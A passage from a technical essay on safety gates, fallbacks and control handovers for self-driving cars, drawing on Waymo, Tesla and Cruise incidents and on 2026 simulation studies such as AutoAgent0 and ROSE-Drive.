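These causes call for different gates. If the software did not recognise the zone, a checker that used the same perception would miss it too. In Phoenix, a gate could have identified the zone from a list of planned closures, without any camera. If the software recognised the zone but gave it too little weight, a separate rule against crossing a line of cones could help, but better perception would not. That rule would need an exception, because entering a closed lane may be the best choice if a lorry is about to hit the car.

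A collision check alone could have approved the Bay Area paths, because cars fit between cones on a freeway. Cones form a barrier only by convention, so a gate has to join them into a line before it can detect that the planned path crosses it. A gate that fired whenever cones were nearby would raise far too many false alarms. If a fleet passed 100,000 coned-off lanes and wrongly entered 11, the gate would raise about 9,000 alarms for each real entry.

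Waymo combined several of these approaches in its fix. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave the zones higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Slowing down is a mild enough response to justify a low threshold. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and let remote staff help more. Freeway service began to resume on June 25.

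That June, Koopman criticised Waymo in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* for waiting until more incidents followed the first. He counted this as the company's third quick fix that led to further incidents and a recall. The earlier two concerned flooded roads and stopped school buses. Later events support at least part of his criticism.

In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the incident to November 5, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, from November 17, places it in the previous week. KQED's dating fits better with Waymo's next recall filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November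 6 and three more on November 9. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's description of a software update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three cars drove into coned-off lanes after that update, whatever the correct date for Route 101.

In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing all the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A check for collisions and lane directions might have found nothing wrong until the car reached the shoulder. To catch the error sooner, a gate would have had to recognise what the police were doing.

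California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations from November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. According to KQED, the restriction will remain until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

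Waymo also paused freeway driving in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 19 it filed two recalls. According to Rivers, they covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A software change had solved one problem before Waymo filed, but at the end of November the company was still working on a remedy for the other. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents.

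For now, the remedy for the closed-lane problem is to keep the cars off freeways, which is like setting g to 1 for every freeway in the switching equation. This prevents every entry into a closed freeway lane, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well.

The incidents also resemble the thought experiment in that a fleet running the same software is like an ensemble of identical copies. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day, and comparing their planned paths might have revealed no disagreement. A gate also couldn't safely treat a car ahead as evidence that a lane was open, since that car might be another robotaxi making the same mistake. The June filing doesn't give the number of Waymo cars that passed the same closures correctly, which would show how consistent the error was.

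### Tesla cars in opposing lanes

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes. The driver serves as the safety gate and has to supervise the system and take over when necessary.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by Tesla cars using FSD, including running red lights and driving against the direction of travel. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles. The opening document lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. Only some of these incidents involve the wrong side of the road. A summary reproduced by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, lists 18 complaints, 2 company crash reports and 2 media reports alleging that cars entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, or crossed double yellow lines. Neowin's *Regulators investigate Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'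 for traffic rule violations* adds that some cars allegedly tried to turn onto a road in the wrong direction.

NHTSA later widened the investigation and sent Tesla a request for information that covers all versions of FSD and includes attempts to enter roads with wrong-way signs. 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* reports a new total of at least 80 violations of all types and a January 19, 2026 deadline for Tesla's reply. In March 2026, Electrek listed the investigation as ongoing, separately from one into FSD's performance in poor visibility.

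Some of the reports allege that the driver had little notice before the car moved into oncoming traffic. As a rough example, a car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.9 metres between its side and the line, so if it drifts sideways at 1 m/s, it reaches the line in 0.9 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice and respond, the car will already be 0.6 metres into the opposing lane. An attentive driver who is good at recognising wrong-way driving can therefore still react too late to prevent it. Displaying the planned path would help only if the driver was looking at it and the system showed the bad turn early enough.

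The 22 reports do not give an error rate for FSD or for its drivers. They leave out drivers who took over in time and did not complain, and there is no count of how often FSD passed similar places correctly. Some reports may also describe the same event, if a driver complained about one that the media covered. Where a report alleges that the car entered an opposing lane, the driver apparently did not prevent it but may have corrected it before a crash.

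Some FSD errors may also be repeatable. NHTSA suggested this about one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where several of the red-light incidents in the same investigation happened. A shared misreading of the junction could explain the repetition, since random errors would be unlikely to keep recurring in one place. Tesla has since taken action at that intersection.

### Missing monitor records

None of these public accounts shows what an internal monitor reported before the car went wrong. Waymo says that an independent onboard layer checks every path its driving system proposes, but the June filing does not mention that layer's output. The layer may have raised no alarm, in which case engineers would repair the signal. If it raised an alarm that another part of the software suppressed, they would repair the switching rule. It may also have switched to a fallback that made the same mistake,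 and then they would repair the fallback.

A passenger's impression cannot establish whether a car's uncertainty score was high. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, as saying that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Visible hesitation might mean that a score was high, but a car can also hesitate because its plan keeps changing while every score stays below its threshold.

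After the Tempe crash, investigators published what the software had detected and when. Records of Tesla crashes are often less informative. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal filings.

NHTSA does ask directly about a safety gate in its visibility investigation. Transport Topics reports a concern that FSD fails to detect degraded camera visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The wrong-way and construction-zone reports identify situations that a gate must catch, but they don't show which gate failed.

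### Each gate in both cases

The table assumes a gate that relies on one signal. Its entries follow from how each signal works and are not measured error rates.

| Gate | What it measures | Error in wrong-way driving | Error near a dangerous zone | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Disagreement among copies of the policy | Misses it when the copies agree | False alarm in a complex scene; miss once the zone is familiar | The legal direction of the lane and whether it is open |
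| Crash predictor | Chance of a crash within a few seconds | Misses it on an empty road, then warns too late | Misses an entry that causes no immediate crash | Training labels that count wrong-way driving and closed-lane entries as failures |
| Predictor trained on interventions | Chance that a person would take over | Misses it if people never corrected a similar drive | False alarm where the people were overcautious | Replays of what the policy would have done without the takeover |
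| Long-term value | Expected outcome under the policy and the fallback | Misses it if training included no similar drives | Either error, if the learned rewards are wrong there | Examples of both outcomes, including moments when the gate did not request help |
| Map and rule check | Planned path against lane directions, closures and obstacles | Miss if the car's position is wrong; false alarm in a contraflow lane | Misses an unlisted closure if the car fits between the cones | Live closures, and cones detected by separate sensors |
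| Human driver | The road, the signs and the car's movement | Notices too late or is not watching | Takes over too early, or trusts the car too long | Earlier notice of the planned path |

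## What takes over, and when control is handed back

When an alarm is right and the policy is certain to crash, p is 1, and the override inequality gives the net benefit of switching as

(1 − q) · H − c.

With the earlier figures of 10,000 units of harm for a crash and 50 for a switch, switching after a correct alarm reduces expected harm by 8,950 units if the fallback avoids nine crashes in ten, and by 4,950 if it avoids half. If the fallback would crash just as badly as the policy, even a correct alarm only adds the 50 units of harm from the switch.

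*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows in simulation how much the choice of fallback matters. The system adds driving skills, such as merging or passing an obstacle, to a learned policy. The policy, AutoMoT, succeeded on 39 of 62 routes by itself. It succeeded on 41 when an engaged skill took over the whole car, with a rule-based planner supplying any path or speed the skill lacked, and on 60 when the skills took only the controls they needed and left the rest to the policy. Both versions detected trouble in the same way, so most of the benefit came from what happened after the switch. Each version ran once per route, and Huang and colleagues chose 18 of the routes because AutoMoT drives them badly.

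The options differ in how soon they act and in the new risks they bring.

| Fallback | Time before it acts | Strength | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the car | Usually one to several seconds, sometimes far longer | Understands unusual scenes | Is not watching, or overreacts |
| Remote helper | Seconds to minutes | Can judge a strange scene while the car waits | Poor connection, or too many cars asking at once |
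| Backup planner | A fraction of a second | Handles hazards its rules cover | May share the policy's perception errors |
| Recovery manoeuvre | Several seconds, if a large model has to choose it | Gets the car past a blockage | Moves the car close to obstacles |
| Stop | A fraction of a second | Reduces impact speed | Rear-end collision, or a blocked road |

### How long a driver needs

Some cars drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. In one collection of 520 cases, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies and averaged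 2.72 seconds. In another, with 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Most distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed around the mean will give some drivers too little time.

Current monitors usually warn too late for a driver to respond in time. The *SRP* monitor's average lead times were 0.7 to 1.2 seconds, but an average driver needs 2.72 seconds just to begin responding, and a car at 50 km/h covers 38 metres in that time. Even a driver who reacts in 1.14 seconds needs another 2.3 seconds to stop from that speed, braking at 6 m/s².

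Cars already on the road can give drivers even less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations where their steering assistance reached its limits. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before.

According to the review, outcomes improve as drivers get more time to take over, but worsen once that time is unnecessarily long, because drivers become less alert and may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. The review proposes giving each driver their predicted takeover time plus a buffer, so a driver likely to need three seconds might get five. This suits hazards known in advance, such as the end of the car's mapped area, but not a failure that the monitor can detect only a second ahead.

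Drivers who are already watching often don't wait for a request to take over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, drivers had started to brake or steer before the assistance disengaged in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action. When the car was closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch to manual control, the danger often peaked after the driver took control. Of 2,031 such cases, 78.5% had a lower minimum time-to-collision in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

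These figures are a good reason to keep automatic emergency braking active after a handover, rather than assuming the emergency is over when the driver first touches the pedal. They don't show that the drivers made matters worse, since the gap was already closing and braking takes time to work.

### A ladder of fallbacks

If no person can respond in time, the car needs something to do first. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, arrange the options as a ladder. In their framework, a robot considers several short action sequences, and a fixed safety check removes any that would break its physical limits or hit something. If none remain, the robot works through four steps:

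1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers verified beforehand.
2. Recover, by reversing to the last position from which it had an acceptable action.
3. Replan, with more candidates, more variety and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a person to operate it remotely, and save the recording for later training.

The paper says that the stop is always available and that the steps run in order until one succeeds. Success must therefore mean that the robot has an acceptable action again, since otherwise the stop would always succeed and no robot would get past the first step. The order makes sense because the slowest source of help comes last, when the robot is already stationary.

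Zhong, Liu and Wang also require developers to report how often the robot uses each step, alongside its collision rate, because a robot could otherwise avoid every collision by stopping all the time. Their tests used simulated manipulation tasks, where a stationary robot is usually safe. Stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, and reversing to its last good position could be worse. A sensible first step there might be to slow down and pull onto the shoulder, but the car would have to detect what is around it.

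### The Cruise pull-over

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was the wrong fallback because the woman was trapped underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

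In its recall filing to NHTSA that November, Cruise said its collision-detection software could make a car pull out of traffic after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was. This could happen, for example, when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, later found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in such cases.

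After a minor scrape, pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, so q is low on average, but it was not low in this state. A fallback needs its own check that it suits the situation, and here that check relied on a wrong description of the collision. The Cruise car would not have dragged the woman if it had been required to stay put after any impact with a possible pedestrian until a person confirmed that it could move. Such a rule would also lead to many more stationary cars and many more requests for help.

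### Remote helpers and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars already had such a rule for traffic lights without power. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut electricity to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that choice. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

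A queue for remote help can grow quickly. Suppose a remote team can answer 60 requests a minute and normally gets 20. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and a new request takes nearly seven minutes to reach a helper. Even if the answers are as good as before, the stationary cars are by then blocking junctions.

Measuring the delay on an ordinary day would not have revealed this, because the cars' requests are usually unrelated, whereas the power cut led them all to send requests for the same reason. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment and would now refine them for a larger fleet. It also planned to send the cars information about power cuts directly, so that they could proceed more decisively. This would reduce the number of requests rather than add staff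 to answer them.

Remote help can also take less of a person's time. In *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026), helpers guide a pavement robot by typing an instruction, drawing a path on the video or setting an arrow for speed and direction, and the robot does the steering. In a test on recorded video, people had to operate the robot 44% less often, assuming that each takeover lasted two seconds. A drawn path can guide the robot for several seconds, so the person's reaction time also matters less. A car moving at 50 km/h would have less time to recover from a late or mistaken instruction.

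### AutoAgent0's recovery manoeuvres

*AutoAgent0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates much of what a remote helper would do, while leaving the driving policy unchanged. A separate detection module describes the scene, and a rule-based check scores the policy's proposed paths for collisions, road boundaries, progress and lane position. If no path passes, a general-purpose model that reads images and text chooses one of 15 manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing and borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle.

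Software then tries different distances and speeds for the chosen manoeuvre and runs the same check on each resulting path. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again. If no path passes within three calls to the model, the car brakes.

The researchers added these parts one at a time to a policy called SparseDriveV2. They tested it on Fail2Drive, a set of 200 simulated routes, half of which contain unusual objects, layouts or behaviour.

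| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the path check, braking if no path passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better scene detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The path check prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed fewer routes because braking in front of an obstacle does not get the car past it. Recovery manoeuvres got the car past obstacles but caused more collisions than braking alone. In a smaller test on 34 routes, the strictest setting of the check eliminated collisions, so it would look best on collision rate alone, but it left 12 routes unfinished when time ran out, compared with 2 at the normal setting.

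The choice of manoeuvre also mattered. When the system picked an available manoeuvre at random, it succeeded on 73.0% of routes and had 0.210 collisions per route, both worse than with braking.

Gates that only slow the car did badly on these routes. On 160 of them, SparseDriveV2 succeeded 63.8% of the time alone, 55.6% with a gate that braked when the RSS distances were too short, and 46.3% with one that slowed the car when the policy was uncertain. But in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026), a gate that stopped the car when uncertainty was high slightly raised the best policy's success rate at simulated junctions without traffic lights, from about 74% to 76%. The results may differ because crossing traffic eventually clears if a car waits, but a barrier across the lane does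 not.

The gains in the *AutoAgent0* tests might be smaller on a road, for two reasons. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the added detection module also uses lidar and radar and includes detectors trained in the same simulator. Extra sensing can't fully explain the gains, because the gates that only slowed the car used the same detectors and still lowered the success rate. The more serious problem is that the simulator paused while the models chose a manoeuvre, which took a median of 4 to 9 seconds. At 50 km/h, a real car would travel more than 60 metres during a 4.5-second decision, so it would have to stop safely before the model could help, as the ladder requires.

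### Taking over only part of the driving

*ROSE-Drive* also leaves the policy unchanged, but it can override steering and speed separately. When a car has to merge, for example, the policy can supply the path while a skill sets when to go and how fast. In the switching equation, steering and speed each have their own g. A small model trained for the purpose proposes a skill for the scene, and the skills calculate their plans from the measured positions and speeds of other vehicles.

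This explains why taking over the whole car worked so badly on the 62 routes. The rule-based planner that replaced the policy's missing paths drove poorly, and when it replaced the policy entirely, only 27 routes succeeded. Overriding a control the policy was handling well raises q unnecessarily.

Both systems improved every policy they were paired with on Fail2Drive. The table gives the share of routes completed successfully.

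| Policy | Alone | With AutoAgent0 | With ROSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 32.0% | 69.0% | not tested |
| SparseDriveV2 | 63.4% | 83.4% | not tested |
| AutoMoT | 64.0% | not tested | 89.0% |
| SimLingo | 67.2% | not tested | 92.0% |
| BridgeDrive | 85.0% | 90.3% | 96.5% |

*ROSE-Drive* used 68 of the 200 routes to improve the skills, so its figures need some care. On the other 132, AutoMoT's success rate still rose from 68.9% to 94.7%. An earlier version of the system, frozen before any work on Fail2Drive, raised AutoMoT's success rate to 82.0% and SimLingo's to 80.0% on the full set. But on held-out routes from an older benchmark, the system did not change AutoMoT's success rate, which was already 93.5% and left little room for a better fallback to help.

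### How rapid switching arises

Suppose a gate takes over when the car is more than 50 centimetres from the lane centre and hands back control once the car is within that distance. Under the policy, the car drifts outward by 10 centimetres per step, and the fallback steers it back just as far. When the car reaches 60 centimetres, the fallback takes over and brings it back to 50. The gate then returns control, and one step later the car is at 60 again. At ten steps a second, this produces five overrides a second while the car stays 50 to 60 centimetres off centre. With a switching penalty of 50 units, 40 seconds of this adds up to the same penalty as a crash.

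A stricter threshold for handing back control, like *ThriftyDAgger*'s, slows the cycle. If the fallback keeps control until the car is within 10 centimetres of the centre, there is one override per second. A minimum takeover time slows the cycle further. If the fallback must drive for at least two seconds, it can centre the car and hold it there, and the next override comes 2.6 seconds after the last. But a fallback that is wrong also stays in control for at least two seconds.

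Designers can also add a cooldown, a period after each handback during which the gate cannot override the policy. In this example, a one-second cooldown would let the car drift a metre off centre, perhaps into the kerb. On a road, a cooldown therefore needs an exception for immediate danger.

Huang and colleagues combine all these kinds of limit in the part of *ROSE-Drive* that switches between two path-following controllers. The second controller takes over when a tracking-error score stays above 1 for 0.3 seconds, and the first returns when the score stays below 0.5 for 0.5 seconds. The second may drive for at most three seconds at a time, and a one-second cooldown follows. The stakes are lower than in an override because both controllers follow the same path.

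### Commitment and cooldown

Abouelazm and colleagues tested such limits during training. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses a car's speed at junctions and can follow a rule-based expert when its uncertainty is high compared with recent values. Once it starts following the expert, it must continue for a fixed number of steps, called the commitment, and it cannot switch to the expert again during a cooldown. The table gives success rates after training, at two traffic densities.

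| Commitment and cooldown | Dense traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 step each | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 steps each | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 10 steps each | 69.6% | 59.3% |
| 10 steps, then 20 | 65.9% | 53.4% |

Five steps of each gave the best result, a gain of 5 to 7 percentage points over training without the expert. Single-step advice from the expert barely helped, probably because one step of braking does not show the policy how to complete a manoeuvre. The results varied by several points between runs, so the ranking of the longer settings is uncertain.

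These success rates come from tests without the expert, so the gain shows that longer stretches of advice teach a policy more. It doesn't establish that five steps is a good minimum takeover time on a road, where the right length depends on how long the manoeuvre takes.

### Blending instead of switching

Another way to avoid abrupt changes is to drop the requirement that g be 0 or 1. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, execute

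(1 − λ) · policy's action + λ · fallback's action,

where λ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks. If the policy steers at 6° and the fallback at 2°, the car steers at 5° when λ is 0.25 and at 3° when it is 0.75. The fallback begins to act before the last moment, and no single threshold exists for the signal to hover around. It worked well on simulated control tasks and on a real cart that balances a pole.

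Blending the policy's steering with the fallback's has the same weakness as taking the mean of an ensemble. If the two would pass a parked car on opposite sides, the blend can steer into it. Blending is safer for speed because the average of two levels of braking is still braking, though it may be too weak.

### Checking that the policy is ready

Thresholds and timers make switching less frequent, but they don't remove its cause. In the drifting example, the policy will leave the lane again however long the fallback drives. *AutoAgent0* returns control as soon as one of the policy's paths passes the check. When braking was the only fallback, the fallback triggered 54 times per kilometre, because the obstacle was still there and the policy's next paths also failed the check. With manoeuvres that got the car past the obstacle, this fell to 20 times per kilometre.

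The gate should therefore hand back control only when the policy can drive safely from the car's new position. In Guan and Li's terms, the car must be back in the feasible set. *ROSE-Drive* approximates this after a merge or crossing by checking that the car has cleared the conflict area, has safe gaps in front and behind, and has a path that will stay free for two seconds whether it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The policy then drives for a trial of up to two seconds, during which the skill can take control back.

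In one simulated merge, the car had joined the traffic at 10.9 m/s, but the policy was designed for at most 9.7 m/s and was commanding full braking. Handing control back then would have made the car brake hard in front of the traffic it had just joined. The skill kept control for another 0.4 seconds until the checks passed, and the trial succeeded 0.2 seconds later.

Without the checks and the trial, the system succeeded on 55 of the 62 routes instead of 60 and had four collisions with vehicles instead of none. These are small numbers from single runs, but the difference is in the expected direction. The method needs a fallback that can resume control at the next step. A driver who has just let go of the wheel can't do that, so a failed trial would require another takeover, with the same delay as the first.

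## Testing a gate in a simulator

If a gate brakes on a real road and no crash follows, the log may not show whether the gate prevented a crash or interrupted a safe drive. In a simulator, a tester can check by going back to the moment of the alarm and letting the policy continue.

Simulation also makes it practical to study failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that showing with confidence that a system's fatality rate matches that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road, and that software changes can require new evidence. Road tests also expose other people to the failures testers hope to find.

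### Running the same moment twice

A paired test compares two continuations of one drive, only one of which includes the override. It can work as follows:

1. Let the policy drive while the gate records its alarms without acting on them.
2. At an alarm, save the state of the simulation, including every road user's position and speed and whatever the policy and the gate hold in memory.
3. Let the policy drive on from that state.
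4. Go back to the saved state, give the fallback control, and let the gate decide when to hand back.
5. Repeat both continuations with different random behaviour by the other road users.
6. Do the same from moments when the gate was silent, to find its misses.

Each pair has one of four results.

| | Fallback avoids a crash | Fallback crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy avoids a crash | Unnecessary override | Ruined drive |
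| Policy crashes | Rescue | Override did not help |

Repetition also gives direct estimates of both p and q for the same moment, which no recording of a real drive can provide. Suppose the policy crashes in 20 of 50 continuations and the fallback in 2 of 50. Then p is about 0.4 and q is about 0.04. Using the earlier figures of 10,000 units of harm for a crash and 50 for a switch, the override prevents about 3,550 units of harm.

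Simulators do not always give the same result twice, even with identical settings, so a tester should also run each route twice without the gate. If 6 routes in 100 switch between success and failure across those two runs, seeing 7 switch when the gate is added is almost no evidence that the gate had an effect.

An average success rate doesn't show how many drives a recovery system caused to fail. The recovery system in *AutoAgent0* raised one policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, measured over three matched repetitions with and without the system. It could have rescued 20 routes in 100 and ruined none, or rescued 30 and ruined 10. A system that ruined 10 would be much worse on ordinary roads, where most drives need no rescue.

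### Changing the hazard as well as the gate

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs each route that contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, with an ordinary route that has the same location and traffic. The success rates of seven learned driving models were, on average, 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes.

Combining both kinds of pairing gives four runs per location. In an invented example, the policy completes 90 of 100 ordinary routes without the gate and 88 with it, and 60 of 100 hazardous routes without the gate and 75 with it. On a benchmark where half the routes are hazardous, the gate raises the completion rate from 75% to 81.5%. If h is the share of drives that contain such a hazard, the gate helps overall only if 15h > 2(1 − h), or h exceeds about 12%. A tester who ran only the hazardous routes would miss the gate's losses on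 ordinary routes and could not calculate this threshold.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses even more closely matched pairs. It inserts a pedestrian or a stationary car into the vehicle's path in real camera recordings, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The paper uses these pairs to test driving models, but they could also be used to test a gate. An alarm only in the edited version is a response to the hazard, while an alarm in both versions is a response to something else in the scene. Because the images are recordings, the test cannot show whether the fallback would have stopped the vehicle in time.

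### What each simulator can test

The Udacity simulator has empty tracks, so it is well suited to testing lane keeping in bad weather. MetaDrive generates its roads, so a gate cannot succeed there by memorising one track.

CARLA has full towns, simulated cameras and traffic that responds to the car. Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on it, has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 scenarios. Fail2Drive comes with tools for writing new scenarios, and a rule-based driver with access to exact positions checks that each one can be solved. But CARLA's images are synthetic, so a policy trained on real camera images may fail there because the simulated ones look different from its training images.

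interPlan, an extension of nuPlan, adds accident sites and jaywalkers, but only as entries in a list of objects, so it can test a planner or a rule check but not a gate that reads camera images. NavSafe-∞ rebuilds recorded nuPlan scenes as realistic images that change as the car moves. *AutoAgent0* also raised success rates in NavSafe-∞ for every policy tested, with some loss of comfort.

| Test | Best suited to | Wrong-way driving | Work zone |
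|---|---|---|---|
| Udacity | Lane keeping in changing weather | Unsuitable without oncoming traffic | Would have to be built |
| MetaDrive | Many generated roads | Start the car facing against its lane | Block a lane with cones and a barrier |
| CARLA with Bench2Drive | Camera policies in responsive traffic | Start the car in an oncoming lane | Use CARLA's standard work zone |
| Fail2Drive | Unfamiliar hazards | Write a new scenario | Use an altered zone, or one beside the car's lane |
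| nuPlan | Planners in real traffic patterns | Move the starting position; recordings rarely provide one | Use a recorded zone or add objects |
| NavSafe-∞ | Camera policies in realistic scenes | Needs views that the recording car may not have captured | Depends on the rebuilt scenes |

### Staging the two hard cases

A useful wrong-way test in CARLA needs two scenarios. In the first, the car starts on the wrong carriageway of a divided road, aligned with the lane lines, and no other vehicle appears for ten seconds. In the second, the car starts in the same place, but cones close the other carriageway and direct its traffic into the car's lane. The stored map is the same in both. The gate should fire in the first scenario but not in the second. Neither an ensemble nor a stored map can ensure both results by itself.

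Placing the car on the wrong side of the road tests the gate, but it doesn't show whether the policy would ever turn onto that side by itself. To test that, the tester has to start the car before the junction and make the turn harder, for instance by hiding the median.

Fail2Drive's RightConstruction scenario can test a gate for false alarms near a dangerous zone. The work zone is in the next lane and does not block the car. SimLingo slows down but usually drives on. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions, swerves as if the zone were in its way and risks hitting another vehicle. A gate that fired because of the work zone's cones would be wrong in most SimLingo runs but might be right with PlanT 2.0, so the test has to score the gate separately for each policy.

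### Traffic that cannot react

The first version of NAVSIM grades a policy's four-second plan while the other cars repeat what they did in the recording. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how much a planner's score on this benchmark depends on seeing the traffic. They replaced a planner's cameras with stored features from earlier drives through the same place, which gave it information about the road but not about the cars currently on it. It still scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original planner. The same change reduced performance much more on Bench2Drive.

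The planner without cameras drove more cautiously, which leads to fewer encounters in four seconds. A gate that merely slowed the car could look safe on such a test for the same reason. The test might also fail to count crashes the gate caused. If the gate brakes hard, a recorded car behind will drive into the tested car, and a benchmark that counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault will not penalize the braking.

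ReactBench-AD provides separate evidence that a driving model can score well and still react poorly. ReCogDrive scores 90.8 on NAVSIM, but when Theodoridis and colleagues put a standing pedestrian in its path, its share of safe plans was at most 0.4 percentage points higher than when it planned without seeing the pedestrian.

Recordings are still useful for counting false alarms in ordinary traffic, because the gate changes what happens next only when it acts. After that point, the recording no longer shows what would have happened.

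### Thresholds chosen on the test

A tester who tries many thresholds and reports the best one will overstate the gate's benefit. Suppose a policy succeeds on 70% of routes and none of 20 thresholds changes that rate. If each threshold gets an independent run of 100 routes, the best result will on average be 8 or 9 percentage points above the true rate.

Stocco and Calzana set SelfOracle's threshold from normal driving alone, without using the darkness, rain and snow from the test. They fitted a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors from those normal drives and chose the level that only a small share, such as one in a thousand, should exceed. *AutoAgent0* compared gates on 160 Fail2Drive routes that were not used for calibration. These routes formed 80 complete pairs, which matters because the two routes in a pair share a location and traffic, so a threshold tuned on one is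 already tuned to those features of the other.

### Networks in place of people

Simulated supervisors are inexpensive and consistent, so many studies, including AIM's, use a trained policy in place of a human supervisor. The policy monitors continuously and takes over at the next time step. At ten decisions a second, an average driver would take about 27 steps just to begin responding.

In a paired test, the tester can partly correct for this by letting the policy keep driving for a realistic delay before the fallback acts. The delay should vary from run to run and sometimes be very long, because a fixed average would leave out drivers who respond too late. Even with a delay, an expert supervisor that compares single actions still doesn't account for the stalled progress that prompts people to intervene.

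### Failures that the gate has already seen

Many CARLA benchmarks test models on the scenarios they trained on, which can hide failures. Gerstenecker and colleagues changed small details of a work zone and scored models out of 100, combining driving score and success rate. When they removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ dropped from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0 dropped from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones but left the sign, even though the model received the exact position of every object. Both models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to one familiar object.

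A failure predictor trained on CARLA crashes, as SRP was, could take the same shortcut. It might learn that a certain sign precedes crashes and then miss a work zone without the sign. Testing on new routes does not reveal this if they contain the same objects. The tester needs to exclude every example of one kind of failure, such as work zones, from the gate's training data and then test the gate on those examples.

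### A supervisor that never fired

Adding a gate can change a policy's score even if the gate never switches control. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, attached a supervisor to LMDrive, a policy that follows text instructions in CARLA. The supervisor was meant to hand control to a rule-based planner under two conditions:

- The route required a turn, but before the junction the policy's path did not point at least 20° to that side.
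- The policy pressed the accelerator, but the car did not move for about 1.5 seconds.

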